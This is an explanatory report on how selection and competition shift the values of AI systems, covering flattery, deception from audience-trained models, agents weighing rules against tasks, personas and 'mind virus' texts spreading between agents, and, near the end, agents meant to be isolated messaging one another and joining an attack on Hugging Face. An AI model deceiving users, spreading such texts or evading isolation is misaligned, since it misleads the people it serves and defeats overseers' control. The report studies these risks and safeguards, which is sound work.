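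These percentages are not values of r. Random choice is also a low baseline, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others, and people working alone would often choose the same ones. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) shows formally that any measure of excess agreement depends on which models and questions the analyst includes and on how the analyst assumes independent models would behave. Kim and colleagues also compared models' answers, but how well diversity protects depends on whether the models' values change together over time. Two models that make the same mistakes today could still receive bad updates in different years.

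Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market and found that diversity helped even though the models were correlated. Firms used language models to rank real CVs for the same job, and each interviewed its top quarter. With 20 firms that each picked a model at random, about 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere. If all the firms had used one model with one fixed ranking, 75% would have got none. If each firm had instead chosen its interviewees at random, the figure would have been about 0.3%, but that isn't a sensible target because competent recruiters would all reject some unsuitable applicants.

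### Similar answers to open questions

Many questions that people ask AI systems have no single correct answer. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, asked more than 70 models 100 such questions from real users and collected 50 answers per question from each model. They converted every answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and measured the similarity between embeddings on a scale where 1 means identical.

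In the main analysis of 25 models, answers from different models had an average similarity of 0.71 to 0.82, compared with 0.1 to 0.2 for answers to unrelated questions. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, from companies in different countries, reached 0.81 and used some of the same phrases to advertise an iPhone case.

The comparison with unrelated questions makes the effect look larger than it is. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) reanalysed answers from 43 of the original models, looking at pairs of answers that gave different ideas in response to the same question, such as time as a river and time as a thief. These pairs had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, about the lower end of the range that Jiang and colleagues found between models. But the original study's same-question pairs scored above 0.8 two to three times as often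 as the different-idea pairs, so some of the effect remained.

Jiang and colleagues reported that metaphors about time formed two main clusters, rivers and weavers. Schaeffer and colleagues found that 90.2% of the 43 models' answers used the river and 3.3% used weaving. The answers are therefore more concentrated than two clusters would suggest, with a long tail of rare ideas. But the river is also an old human metaphor, and neither study measured how often people choose it. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers online, then set them aside because they suspected that AI had written most of them. Kim and colleagues do cite a study by Wenger and Kenett in which models' answers to creative tasks were much more alike than people's.

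Similar text can also come from different reasoning. Burtch (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture*, found that programs submitted to online data-science contests had become more alike in their literal code, but found no evidence that contestants' approaches had converged. A regulator who tested for diversity by comparing text could reject models that reason differently because their wording is similar, or approve models that share a fault but phrase it differently. Measuring the tendency of concern directly, such as how often each model flatters, would be more useful.

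### Which differences to require

The right requirement depends on why models are similar. *Is Convergence Inevitable?* (Fortier, Chen and West, 2026) traces the similarity to pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text.

They fine-tuned a pretrained Llama model on about 1,000 examples, including 30 that showed how to write a metaphor, none of them about time. The model still tended to compare time to a river. They then added one example that compared time to a sandwich, but the model did not adopt that metaphor, and the river appeared in 48% of its answers. The model learned such an implausible metaphor only when the training data contained five to seven copies of the example. Fine-tuning strengthened existing preferences much more easily than it created new ones.

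A diversity requirement should ask for separately pretrained models and also cover the rewards used after pretraining. The evidence above suggests that two products fine-tuned from one base model add little diversity. That may hold for metaphors but not for values, which shifted during later training in both Betley and colleagues' experiments and the GPT-4o update of April 2025. The values of five models with different base weights could still shift in the same direction if their developers all rewarded them for high user ratings.

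### How diversity gives selection something to act on

Selection has nothing to act on when all models behave alike, and a diversity requirement may supply the differences it needs.

Suppose a model's success rises with its flattery, so that w = 1 + b(z − mean z). Substituting this into the selection term gives

Cov(w, z) = b × Var(z)

where Var(z) is the variance of flattery across the models. Selection therefore grows with the square of the spread. In the table, each extra 10 points of flattery adds 20% to a model's growth in share, so b is 0.02 per point. All five models start with equal shares.

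| Flattery of the five models | Rise from a 10-point update to one | Rise from selection in the first year |
|---|---|---|
| 20% in all five | 2 points | 0 |
| 18, 19, 20, 21 and 22% | 2 points | 0.04 points |
| 10, 15, 20, 25 and 30% | 2 points | 1 point |

All three groups protect equally well against a single bad update, but the widest produces 25 times as much selection as the middle one.

Selection then reduces the diversity the regulator required. If the models in the last row keep their first year's relative growth rates for ten years, the most flattering one gets about 60% of use, and average flattery reaches 27%. An update that changed that model's flattery by 10 points would then move the average by 6 points, so the population would have become more flattering and lost most of its protection.

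A cap on each model's share limits both problems. With a 40% cap, the most flattering model would reach its limit in the fifth year. Average flattery could never exceed 26%, the level it would reach if the two most flattering models had 40% each and the next had 20%. Requiring five developers without a cap would not have this effect.

The regulator could also require a licence for each model in a diverse population, though this would somewhat weaken the protection that diversity gives. If it refused any model that flattered in more than 20% of its answers, only three of the five would remain, and a 10-point update to one of them would move the average by 3.3 points instead of 2. The best population would have models that all behave acceptably and fail for different reasons. This is hard to achieve, because the shared data and methods that make models behave alike may also cause them to fail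 for the same reasons.

Variation among models can help or harm, depending on what users and firms reward. Where buyers prefer honest systems, wide variation lets honest ones gain market share quickly. In Lo and Zhao's model, a population can recover from a wrong target only if some lineage has kept the right behaviour, and a monoculture has no other lineages that might have kept it.

### Whether a deviant system is easier to notice and leave

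Supporters of diversity can reply that it makes a bad system stand out and lets its users switch to another. If four assistants flatter in about 12% of their answers and a fifth does so in 30%, an auditor can see at once which one to investigate. If there were only one assistant, the auditor could compare it only with its own past behavior.

Engineers have long used disagreement between programs as a warning. Knight and Leveson describe a Swedish railway system around Gothenburg in which two separately written programs controlled the signals. If their results differed, the lights turned red, because stopping the trains was safe whichever program was right. A bank could similarly hold a payment when two models disagree about it, but a chatbot that answers personal questions has no equally safe default.

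Comparison detects only faults that the systems don't share. The Google and Writer models would have agreed on almost every question that both got wrong, about a fifth of the test. If all five assistants became more flattering in the same year, none would stand out, and an auditor would need old snapshots to see the change.

Using an AI model as the auditor makes this worse. When Kim and colleagues had one model grade the others' answers, it overrated models less accurate than itself because it marked wrong answers as correct when they matched its own. The bias was strongest for models from the same company. A regulator that uses AI judges for such comparisons should therefore check each one against human labels.

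Even when people notice a deviant system, they may not want to leave it. A bank has good reason to drop a model that makes unauthorised payments, because the bank bears the loss, but users who enjoy flattery have no such reason to drop a model that flatters them. Many who protested against the loss of GPT-4o wanted to keep it partly for its warmth. The reply is therefore convincing for faults that the people choosing the system can see and dislike. A wider choice of models may only make it easier for users who enjoy flattery to find one that flatters them more.

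## Market structure and what competition rewards

Giving people more AI systems to choose from improves average behaviour only if they tend to choose the better-behaved ones. When they do, Cov(w, z) in the Price equation is negative, because systems that flatter, deceive or break rules lose usage share.

Whether competition rewards flattery can depend on who the customers are. Suppose consumers account for 70% of conversations and businesses for 30%, and every assistant starts with the same mix of customers. Each extra 10 points of flattery raises an assistant's growth in share by 10% among consumers, who enjoy it, and lowers it by 20% among businesses, who want accurate advice. The overall effect is 0.7 × 10% − 0.3 × 20%, or +1%, so flattery slowly spreads. If businesses accounted for 60% of conversations and everyone's preferences stayed the same, the effect would be −8% and flattery would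 decline.

Buyers can reward only what they notice. A company can compare two assistants' prices in an afternoon, but may need months to discover that one hides its mistakes. Until then, that assistant gains or loses market share for other reasons, and hiding mistakes becomes more or less common as a result.

Competition also influences training, because developers watch figures such as daily users and ratings. A developer that trains its next version to raise these figures builds its customers' preferences into the model, as OpenAI did when it used thumbs-up ratings for the GPT-4o update of April 2025. Customers therefore affect the average behaviour of AI systems both by switching between them (selection) and by influencing how developers train them (within-system change).

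### Whether competition favours selfish systems

In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks (2023) argues that natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour and may become a dominant force in AI development because competition weakens safety measures. He concludes that the most influential AI agents will probably be selfish, even if some developers build altruistic ones.

In Hendrycks's main example, one company tells its agent never to break the law, while a less scrupulous rival tells its agent not to get caught. The less constrained agent can do everything the other can, plus some profitable illegal things, so it will generally do better. Companies also remove human checks to save money after months without a correction. Hendrycks adds that a system can spread by appearing useful even if it isn't.

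Boudry and Friederich reply in *The Selfish Machine?* that Lewontin's three conditions are too weak to support this conclusion. Dog breeding meets all three, yet many breeds are meek and obedient because breeders kept aggressive animals from reproducing. The result depends on whether selection is blind or guided by someone with foresight. So far, AI systems are domesticated in this sense, since people decide which ones to develop and release. Boudry and Friederich agree that AI systems could become dangerously selfish if they "go feral", copying themselves and competing without human supervision.

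Boudry and Friederich cite aviation and nuclear power as technologies that became safer despite competition. Airlines compete partly on their safety records, and the security failures behind the 1988 Lockerbie bombing contributed to Pan Am's bankruptcy. Boudry and Friederich accept that AI has many more uses than a reactor and is harder to understand. But breeders also worked for centuries without understanding genetics, and their selection was still not blind, although it sometimes produced poisonous potatoes.

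In *Consumers vs. mates as a source of selection pressure* (Marginal Revolution, March 2026), the economist Tyler Cowen also considers the pressures fairly benign. A model spreads when it pleases its customers, which favours usefulness and sycophancy. He makes an exception for military buyers, who he thinks value obedience to an extreme degree. There he sees the danger in the people giving the orders, not in the models' own tendencies. Boudry and Friederich similarly write that "domesticated" does not mean "safe".

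Boudry and Friederich dispute Hendrycks's second premise. They accept that blind selection tends to produce selfishness, but deny that a market selects blindly. The disagreement is therefore about whether the people who choose AI systems will notice harmful traits in time, and whether they will act against those traits when doing so means losing money or market share.

The dispute is also partly about what "selfish" means. Hendrycks calls behaviour selfish if it helps a system spread at others' expense, whatever the system intends. Boudry and Friederich call an agent selfish only if its own survival is one of its unconditional goals. A flattering assistant that gains users by giving them bad advice is selfish in the first sense but not the second.

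For value shift, the case for domestication is weakest when buyers enjoy a harmful trait or the harm falls on other people. Most customers resemble the keepers in what Darwin called unconscious selection, who favoured certain animals without planning to change the breed. Each may choose sensibly and still contribute to a change that nobody intended. Cowen's benign picture includes sycophancy, so average flattery could rise even if selection is benign in his sense.

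### Moloch's Bargain

*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) tested what happens when developers train models to win over an audience. The study used two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to write sales pitches for electronics, campaign statements for political candidates and social media posts about news stories.

1. The model writes two versions of a message from the same source, such as a product description.
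2. Twenty simulated people, all played by GPT-4o mini with different personalities, comment on the versions and choose one.
3. The researchers train the model on the version that the majority preferred, together with the reasoning that led to it. In a second method, called text feedback, they also train it to predict the audience's comments.
4. The trained model competes with the original on 1,024 new sources, and GPT-4o checks each message for problems such as false claims.

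The table gives the results for text feedback. A win rate of 50% means the audience liked the trained and original models equally.

| Task and problem | Model | Win rate after training | Messages with the problem: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, misrepresentation | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| | Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections, disinformation | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
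| | Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, disinformation | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| | Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

The rate of problems rose in 18 of 20 comparisons across both training methods and five kinds of problem, even though the models were prompted to stay truthful. In both exceptions, Llama produced less disinformation on social media as it became more popular, so winning an audience doesn't always require more deception.

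The paper's headline figures are relative increases, which can make small changes look large. Misrepresentation in Qwen's sales pitches rose by 40%, from about 9 pitches in 1,024 to 13. The abstract compares a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14% rise in deceptive marketing, but the figures come from different training methods.

The gains in popularity were more robust than the rises in deception. Real people preferred the trained Llama's product descriptions in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56.2%, close to the simulated result. El and Zou repeated the experiment with simulated people described only by details such as age, education and income. The trained models again won, and on average misrepresentation rose by 18% and populist language by 19%, but disinformation in elections did not rise. Real customers might punish false claims that a simulated audience can't check.

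In this experiment, market pressure acts only by changing the individual system. Suppose two identical copies of Qwen each have half of a social media audience, and training one of them raises its share to 57.5%. Average disinformation rises from 1.7% to about 3.5%. Because both copies behaved alike at the start, Cov(w, z) is zero and the whole rise comes from E[w Δz]. A review of the trained version before release could catch the rise, but a rule that only made it easier for customers to switch would not.

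### How rewards divide an agent's copies

*Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026) models an agent that must sometimes choose between completing its task and following a rule. As in Lo and Zhao's simulation of adaptation speeds, all copies in a lineage face the same choice, and those that take the unrewarded action leave no descendants.

Suppose the environment rewards the task in 80% of generations and the rule in 20%. A single copy does best by always choosing the task, because it then succeeds 80% of the time, but a lineage whose copies all did this would soon die out. If a fraction f of the copies choose the task, long-run growth depends on

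0.8 log f + 0.2 log(1 − f)

The derivative, 0.8/f − 0.2/(1 − f), is zero when f = 0.8. The fastest-growing lineage therefore divides its copies in the same proportions as the rewards, even though each copy then succeeds only 68% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2).

In this model, making agents follow a rule more often requires rewarding them more often for following it. If customers and regulators rewarded following the rule in 60% of conflicts, the best lineage would follow it 60% of the time. It would never break the rule if they never rewarded breaking it.

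This result assumes that an unrewarded copy leaves no descendants at all. As Brennan and colleagues note, the best division can change under milder conditions. Suppose an unrewarded copy of either kind leaves a fraction s of the usual number. Growth then depends on

0.8 log(f + s(1 − f)) + 0.2 log(1 − f + sf)

At f = 1, the derivative is (1 − s)(0.8 − 0.2/s), which is positive whenever s is above 0.25. Agents that always choose the task then grow fastest. If breaking the rule halved the growth of a company's agents in one generation out of five, they would still outgrow more careful agents. Rare penalties therefore have to be severe to change which agents spread.

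Brennan and colleagues compare three policies for choosing between the task and the rule.

| Policy | How the agent chooses | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Task-only | It always pursues the task | The lineage dies out when the environment first rewards the rule |
| Fixed weights | It scores the task and the rule with fixed weights | A valuable enough task outweighs any rule |
| Learned | It counts how often the environment has rewarded each action in each situation | Later training can undo what it learned |

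They call the third policy socialization when people supply the rewards. Suppose an agent must choose between finishing a task and following a rule. It starts with one imaginary case favouring each, and chooses each action in proportion to the cases that have favoured it. After 98 real cases in which people rewarded following the rule, it breaks the rule 1% of the time. If a developer then trains it in a test environment that rewards only finished tasks, 98 more cases raise that rate to 50%. An agent with 998 earlier cases would need 998 more to reach 50%.

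However, 25 such cases raise the first agent's violation rate to 21%, so violations can become common well before they become the agent's usual behaviour. An agent that remembered only its last 50 cases would reach a violation rate of 50% after about 25 such cases. Limiting an agent's memory to stop it accumulating bad habits can therefore also make it forget good ones.

A fixed prohibition avoids this problem because later experience can't undo it. Brennan and colleagues find that it suits cases where a single violation could end a deployment, although a mistaken prohibition can also do harm. They also caution that a badly designed environment can socialize an agent towards harmful behaviour just as effectively. Their experiments use small neural networks and don't establish that deployed language models learn in the same way.

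### Levers that change what competition rewards

| Lever | What it changes | Where it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Liability | Companies pay for harm to others | Victims can't prove what caused the harm |
| Procurement standards | A large buyer refuses systems that fail its tests | The buyer rewards the wrong trait |
| Disclosure of test results | Buyers see traits they would otherwise miss | Some buyers like the trait |
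| Ease of switching | More buyers act on their preferences | It also speeds up harmful selection |
| Merger control | Fewer rivals come under one owner | Separate companies can still build similar models |

Liability is most useful when the people harmed did not choose the system. El and Zou point out that deceptive marketing and disinformation usually harm the public, while the company pays only if a court holds it liable. In one of their examples, a trained model told buyers that a watch case was made of silicone, which the product description didn't mention. US consumer law already forbids such deceptive claims, and a buyer can easily prove that the claim was false. Someone whose assistant praised a bad business plan would find it much harder to show that the flattery caused the loss. But very large penalties can favour systems that fake compliance, as in Lo and Zhao's model of licensing.

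A procurement standard works like a licence that covers only one buyer's share of use. If a health service with 20% of a market refuses assistants that flatter too much, developers have a reason to make them flatter less. If developers sell everyone the same version, the improvement also reaches the other 80%. Harmful traits could spread the same way. If defence buyers reward unconditional obedience, that trait could reach civilian products built on the same models.

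Disclosure works best when buyers dislike the trait it reveals. Boudry and Friederich describe airlines competing on their safety records, which works because passengers want to be safe. Users who enjoy flattery might choose the assistant that scores highest for it. Publishing results also gives developers a reason to train their models to score well on the test.

Making it easier to switch assistants strengthens selection in whichever direction it already runs. If twice as many people act on their preferences, the selection term roughly doubles, whether they prefer honesty or flattery. Requiring companies to let users export their data could make switching easier. Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026) reports that in September a US judge ordered Google to let website publishers export their data from its advertising tools. The order doesn't cover AI assistants.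 A similar rule for assistants could let users take their saved memory to a competitor, though that memory might carry over the old assistant's habits.

Merger control can stop one company from buying its rivals and moving their users to a single model. Mayer Brown's *Antitrust At Scale* (2026) reports that the European Commission has overhauled its merger guidelines for the first time in 20 years. To guard against value shift, an authority would also need to assess whether the companies' models would remain independent after the merger. Partial ownership complicates that assessment because a shareholder may influence several developers without buying any of them outright. AI Central's *The “Safety” Cartel*, a critical newsletter article, puts Microsoft's stake in OpenAI at roughly 27%.

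### Agreements on safety and pace

Developers could also agree to change how they compete. A company that fears a rival will release first has a reason to cut its testing short, and a shared commitment could remove that reason. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow the development of its most capable models. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* explains that his first step was to place independent evaluators inside each company, which a company can do alone.

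Coordinating the pace of development requires rivals to talk to one another. Miller (2026) reports in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that Amodei asked for an antitrust waiver to allow this, and that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind endorsed variations of his proposal within hours.

A lawsuit soon followed. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that four consumers alleged that Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google had agreed to slow AI, and based their complaint on the companies' public statements. Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) says the alleged harm fell on paid subscribers. Publicly endorsing a slowdown does not prove an agreement, but the case shows that companies risk being sued even for discussing a slowdown openly.

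The Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, restricts agreements between competitors that reduce output. Its effect depends on what they agree to do.

| What competitors do together | How competition law is likely to treat it |
|---|---|
| Share technical details of attacks and vulnerabilities | Unlikely to raise concerns if they leave out prices, output and business plans |
| Test models jointly | Often acceptable if the cooperation is reasonably necessary for safety |
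| Agree on release dates, capabilities or pace | Serious risk, because a court may see a restriction on output or innovation |
| Agree not to exceed the legal minimum on safety | Serious risk, because they stop competing on quality |

The first row reflects a 2014 policy statement on cybersecurity, which Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* describes as a possible model for AI. The last row has a precedent in Europe, where, according to Clubic's *Les géants de l’IA veulent ralentir*, carmakers worked together on technology to reduce emissions, then agreed not to go beyond what the law required. The European Commission fined them about $1 billion. An agreement among AI companies to tolerate a certain rate of flattery could do similar damage by removing their reason to offer anything better.

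US officials have shown little enthusiasm for an antitrust exemption. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies asked both Congress and federal regulators for a broad one. Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson said that "regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning that it could protect established companies from newcomers. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request a ruse. In Europe, the top competition enforcer says that competition mitigates risk, according to the title of Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*.

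Clubic cites a serious counterargument from David Lawrence, a former policy director of the Justice Department's antitrust division. He holds that agreements to prevent a catastrophe increase output and promote competition, and he thinks existing law already protects them as restrictions that serve a legitimate joint purpose. John Bergmayer of the advocacy group Public Knowledge suggests that the companies should have proposed common safety protocols, with slower releases as a side effect. His proposal looks legally safer, and it deals more directly with how models should behave.

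Guidance from the authorities is a possible compromise, and the Justice Department was considering it in September 2026. Among antitrust experts questioned for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the most common answer was to reject an exemption but welcome guidance. The Chamber, a business lobby, chose the experts and published no counts, so this is weak evidence of wider opinion. According to Mondaq, guidance governs only how the agencies use their own discretion, so private plaintiffs can still sue, as in the consumer lawsuit.

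Even a lawful agreement on the pace of releases would not by itself make AI systems more honest. Developers would have more time to review updates, but users would wait longer for faulty models to be replaced, and companies outside the agreement might gain market share. Suppose the members' models account for 90% of use and flatter users in 15% of answers, while an outsider's model accounts for 10% and flatters in 30%. If the members' delays let the outsider reach 20% of use, the average rate of flattery rises from 16.5% to 18%. If the agreement also limited model behaviour, it would directly address the values of its members' models, but not those of the outsider's.

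### Many rivals or few

Competition among many companies puts more pressure on each to please customers and gives selection a wider variety of systems to act on. With few companies, the pressure is weaker, but each failure affects more people.

Suppose one market has ten companies of equal size and another has two. The companies in the first train on user ratings, and their models each become 1 point more flattering every year. The companies in the second face less competitive pressure, and their models become only 0.2 points more flattering every year. After five years, average flattery has risen by 5 points in the first market and 1 point in the second. But if one company's model unexpectedly becomes 10 points more flattering, the average rises by 1 point in the first market and 5 points in the second. Accidents are therefore more frequent but smaller when there are more companies, unless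 the companies' failures are strongly correlated. Having few companies may be better if slow drift is the main risk, while having many may be better if society could not cope with a sudden failure.

However, stronger competition does not necessarily lead to more flattery. Clubic reports that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argues that companies have a strong incentive to correct their models because customers won't buy a dangerous product. This is plausible when customers can recognise the danger and switch to another company.

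Hendrycks describes a hopeful scenario in which one dominant developer, run by trustworthy researchers, shapes nearly all advanced AI, though he considers it highly improbable. Such dominance would remove most of the pressure from rivals, but the outcome would depend on that developer's intentions and competence. Regulation can instead keep several companies in the market and make harmful ways of winning customers unprofitable for all of them.

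None of the studies above measures how strongly competition shifts the values of deployed systems. El and Zou trained single models, and Brennan and colleagues studied idealised agents and small networks. Neither study tracked the usage shares of real products. Researchers still need to measure how much faster or slower an assistant gains users when it flatters more, with its price and abilities held constant. A provider's A/B test can show whether its own users return more often to a flattering version, but not whether they would leave for a competitor. Researchers could compare usage shares and behaviour before and after a merger or the introduction of a right to export saved conversations.

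## Checking a set of safeguards for gaps

Regulators and buyers usually combine several safeguards, but a long list can still leave one cause of value shift untouched. There are five failures to check for:

- People move between systems that have not changed.
- Systems change while their shares of use stay the same.
- Competition leads developers to change their systems.
- Behaviour passes between systems as text, such as a saved prompt or a message from one agent to another.
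- Systems spread through channels that the safeguards don't reach, such as copies on people's own computers.

Someone judging a proposed set can work through six steps.

1. Choose the population and the tendency, and decide how large a rise in a year would be acceptable.
2. Write down one realistic way each failure could happen in this population.
3. Name the safeguard that should limit each failure, and the person with the power to use it.
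4. Calculate the rise that remains if the safeguard works, and again if it fails.
5. Name who would notice the failure, from what data and how soon.
6. Check whether any safeguard makes another failure more likely.

### Which safeguards cover which failures

In the table, "yes" means that the safeguard can largely prevent the failure if someone enforces it well. These entries are judgements, not measurements.

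| Safeguard | People switch between unchanged systems | Systems change, shares hold | Competition changes systems | Behaviour spreads as text | Systems spread outside regulated channels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deployment licensing | Partly: keeps out systems that fail the test | Only if changes need a new licence | Only if changes need a new licence | No | No |
| Withdrawal | Partly: removes one system | Partly: removes a system that has got worse | No: its successor faces the same pressure | No: saved text can move to the successor | No: copies keep running |
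| Diversity requirements | Partly: a cap limits one system's gains | Partly: one bad update affects fewer people | No: rivals face the same pressure | Partly: a text may work on only some models | No |
| Market rules | Yes, if they change what wins users | No | Yes, if they change what wins users | No: data export can speed it up | Partly: liability can reach some sellers |
| Weight freezing | No | Partly: memory, instructions and tools can still change | Partly: delays retraining | No | No |
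| Update review | No | Yes, for the tendencies it tests | Partly: blocks bad versions but leaves the pressure | No: there is no update to review | No |
| Memory limits | No | Partly: stops drift from stored notes | No | Partly: text can still act within a session | No |

A provider can freeze its systems' weights, review their updates and limit their memory, but none of these safeguards stops people from switching to a rival's more flattering system.

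Competition has its own column because the pressure to compete remains after a reviewer blocks a bad version. El and Zou found that training models to win over an audience usually made them more deceptive, so a developer that is still competing will probably produce another bad version.

The last two columns are the emptiest. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) warn that measures designed for single agents may not address the risks that arise when agents interact, and point out that developers still build and test AI systems in isolation.

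### What each kind of safeguard leaves

The earlier example of two assistants shows how much each kind of safeguard can do. "Frozen" here means the weights, instructions, tools and memory all stay fixed.

| Safeguards | Final shares (A, B) | Final flattery (A, B) | Mean | Rise from 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30%, 70% | 14%, 32% | 26.6% | 6.6 points |
| Both systems frozen | 30%, 70% | 10%, 30% | 24.0% | 4.0 points |
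| Shares held fixed | 50%, 50% | 14%, 32% | 23.0% | 3.0 points |
| Both kinds, each half effective | 40%, 60% | 12%, 31% | 23.4% | 3.4 points |
| Both kinds, fully effective | 50%, 50% | 10%, 30% | 20.0% | 0 |

The rise left by freezing and the rise left by holding shares add up to 7.0 points, 0.4 more than the unprotected rise. The difference is the interaction term met earlier, each assistant's change in share times its change in flattery:

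(−0.2 × 4) + (0.2 × 2) = −0.4 points

Holding the shares fixed keeps half of all use on A, whose flattery rose most, and so exposes more people to that rise.

The interaction can also be positive. If B's flattery had risen by 4 points and A's by 2, the unprotected rise would have been 7.4 points, 0.4 more than the two remainders together. A positive interaction is likely when the developer of the fastest-growing product also trains hardest on user ratings.

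A safeguard's value therefore depends on what else is in place. Freezing both assistants removes 2.6 points when nothing else protects users, but 3.0 points when shares are already fixed. Two half-effective safeguards leave a rise of 3.4 points, less than the 4.0 left by a perfect freeze. A buyer who can't afford a complete freeze may do better with moderate measures of both kinds.

### How text adds to the average

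When a system reads text that changes its behaviour, the effect appears in E[w Δz], as the effect of an update does. But the text can also spread from system to system, so it has its own usage share.

If a text appears in a fraction p of conversations and raises flattery in them by d points, it raises average flattery across all conversations by p × d points. For example, a text that raises flattery by 20 points adds 0.2 points to the average when 1% of conversations contain it, and 2 points when 10% do. This rise happens without any change in model weights and without anyone switching assistants. An auditor who tests only the default products would miss all of it.

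### Personas that users carry between chatbots

Some users deliberately move text between systems to recreate a chatbot's personality. Several people interviewed for *Large Language Lovers* (2026) had moved an AI companion from ChatGPT to Claude, Grok, Gemini, Le Chat or a model on their own computer, generally by copying its memory logs and custom instructions. One said the companion "still says all the same things" on Grok, though a little less poetically. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (2026) describes users preserving companions through character descriptions, exported chats and personality prompts.

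Other users share such text publicly. For *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, Lopez (2025) looked through at least hundreds of accounts, mostly on Reddit, and found two kinds. "Seeds" are short prompts meant to bring out a certain type of mystical persona in any chatbot, while "spores" are longer files that let a particular persona continue elsewhere. Lopez tried a few seeds, and about half produced a similar persona, even in the newer ChatGPT 5. Most cases seemed to have started with GPT-4o, and users fairly often carried the personas to other models.

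Lopez interprets many of these personas as parasitic, because they persuade users to spread them and often reinforce false beliefs. A reader's comment on *The Rise of Parasitic AI* suggests instead that users are trying to help personas they believe are sentient, which would make the spread misguided altruism. *Persona Parasitology* examines what the comparison with parasites would predict, while acknowledging important differences. The accounts that Lopez sought out on Reddit can't settle which explanation is right or show how common the behaviour is. The dispute matters little for choosing safeguards, since the text spreads either way.

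It is less certain that the behaviour moves with the text, because most of the evidence is users' own impressions. Lai found that people protesting against the loss of GPT-4o saw their companion as inseparable from that model, so to them a copied prompt would not have brought it back. In *When AI Companions Disappear* (2026), a study of Chinese users, one person was dissatisfied with a companion after moving it and kept checking whether it remembered their shared history. An auditor could measure the transfer by loading the same exported text into several systems and comparing how much each one flatters users with and without it.

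Providers also encourage people to carry text over. Anthropic's *Adapting to new model personas after deprecations* suggests using memory, custom styles and project instructions to help a new model match a user's preferences. *Does Your Agent's Memory Survive a Model Upgrade?* (2026) points out that when a company upgrades an agent, the new model reads memories that the old one wrote. The review should therefore load those memories too.

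Text can also reach later models through their training data. *Sydney Telling Fables on AI and Humans* (2026) tests this with Sydney, the codename of Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Twelve models write fables under three conditions: with no instructions, with Sydney's leaked original instructions, or with only the sentence "You are Sydney". If the single sentence brings out the old persona, the model has probably learned it from text about Sydney. Memory limits would not prevent a model from learning a persona this way, but a review of the new model could catch it.

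### Experiments on text that agents pass on

Agents can also pass text to one another without a user's help. *Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) studies ideas that lead an agent to spread them. An AI model repeatedly rewrote the starting prompts, and the researchers kept the versions that spread best. The results therefore show what deliberately designed text can do, not how often such text arises by itself.

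In one experiment, six agents worked on a shared coding project. The researchers gave one of them a belief to spread and let it only send messages. They counted another agent as converted only if it clearly advocated the belief in its own memory file. Harmless beliefs, such as a love of whales, spread among agents built on most of the models tested. The belief that AI should dominate humans spread among agents built on DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen 3.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, but not among those built on Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 or GPT-5.4. When the first agent could message only one other agent, so that the belief had to spread through that agent, few others adopted it.

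A second experiment tested longer chains. At each meeting, two agents briefly exchanged messages, then lost the conversation and kept only their files. One of these files, which the agent could edit, became part of its standing instructions at the next meeting. When a text called for a specific action, such as creating a file with an advertisement, agents that had saved the text in their standing instructions passed it on in 55% of meetings. Agents that had saved it elsewhere passed it on in 17%, mostly because they didn't try. An operator can therefore block the most effective route by preventing agents from editing their own standing instructions.

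If a carrier passes a text on in a fraction p of its meetings, the text will tend to spread when each carrier meets more than 1/p new agents. If p is 55%, two are enough. This threshold is also a reason to require a diversity of models. At the same 55% rate, a carrier that meets four new agents would pass the text to 2.2 of them on average if all were susceptible. If only 40% ran on a susceptible model and the rest were immune, the average would fall to 0.88, and the text would gradually die out.

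GPT-5.4 was about as likely as the smaller Haiku 4.5 to pass on the action texts, so more capable models were not always less susceptible. A short warning in an agent's standing instructions almost completely stopped the spread, even when the researchers tried to develop texts that would overcome it. Some agents with the warning also persuaded a carrier to delete the text.

Some texts kept spreading after losing their original message. One that began by promoting American dominance became a note about the computers the agents ran on. A monitor that searches only for the original idea would miss the later versions, so it should also look for passages that many agents have copied.

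Papadopoulos and colleagues call the risk real but currently limited. The texts they designed mostly failed on a simulated social network, where agents were more suspicious and other posts competed for attention. On Moltbook, a real social network for AI agents, they found several attempts at spreading, but none was very successful.

### The agents' message board at OpenAI

The largest documented case of agents influencing one another occurred in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing agents on hacking tasks. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), agents that were supposed to work in isolation began exchanging messages, and many of them then joined an attack on Hugging Face. METR, which evaluates AI systems, carried out the investigation with a researcher from Redwood Research.

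| Date in July 2026 | What METR reports |
|---|---|
| 6 | OpenAI erases messages that agents left during earlier runs |
| 7 | OpenAI restarts the tests |
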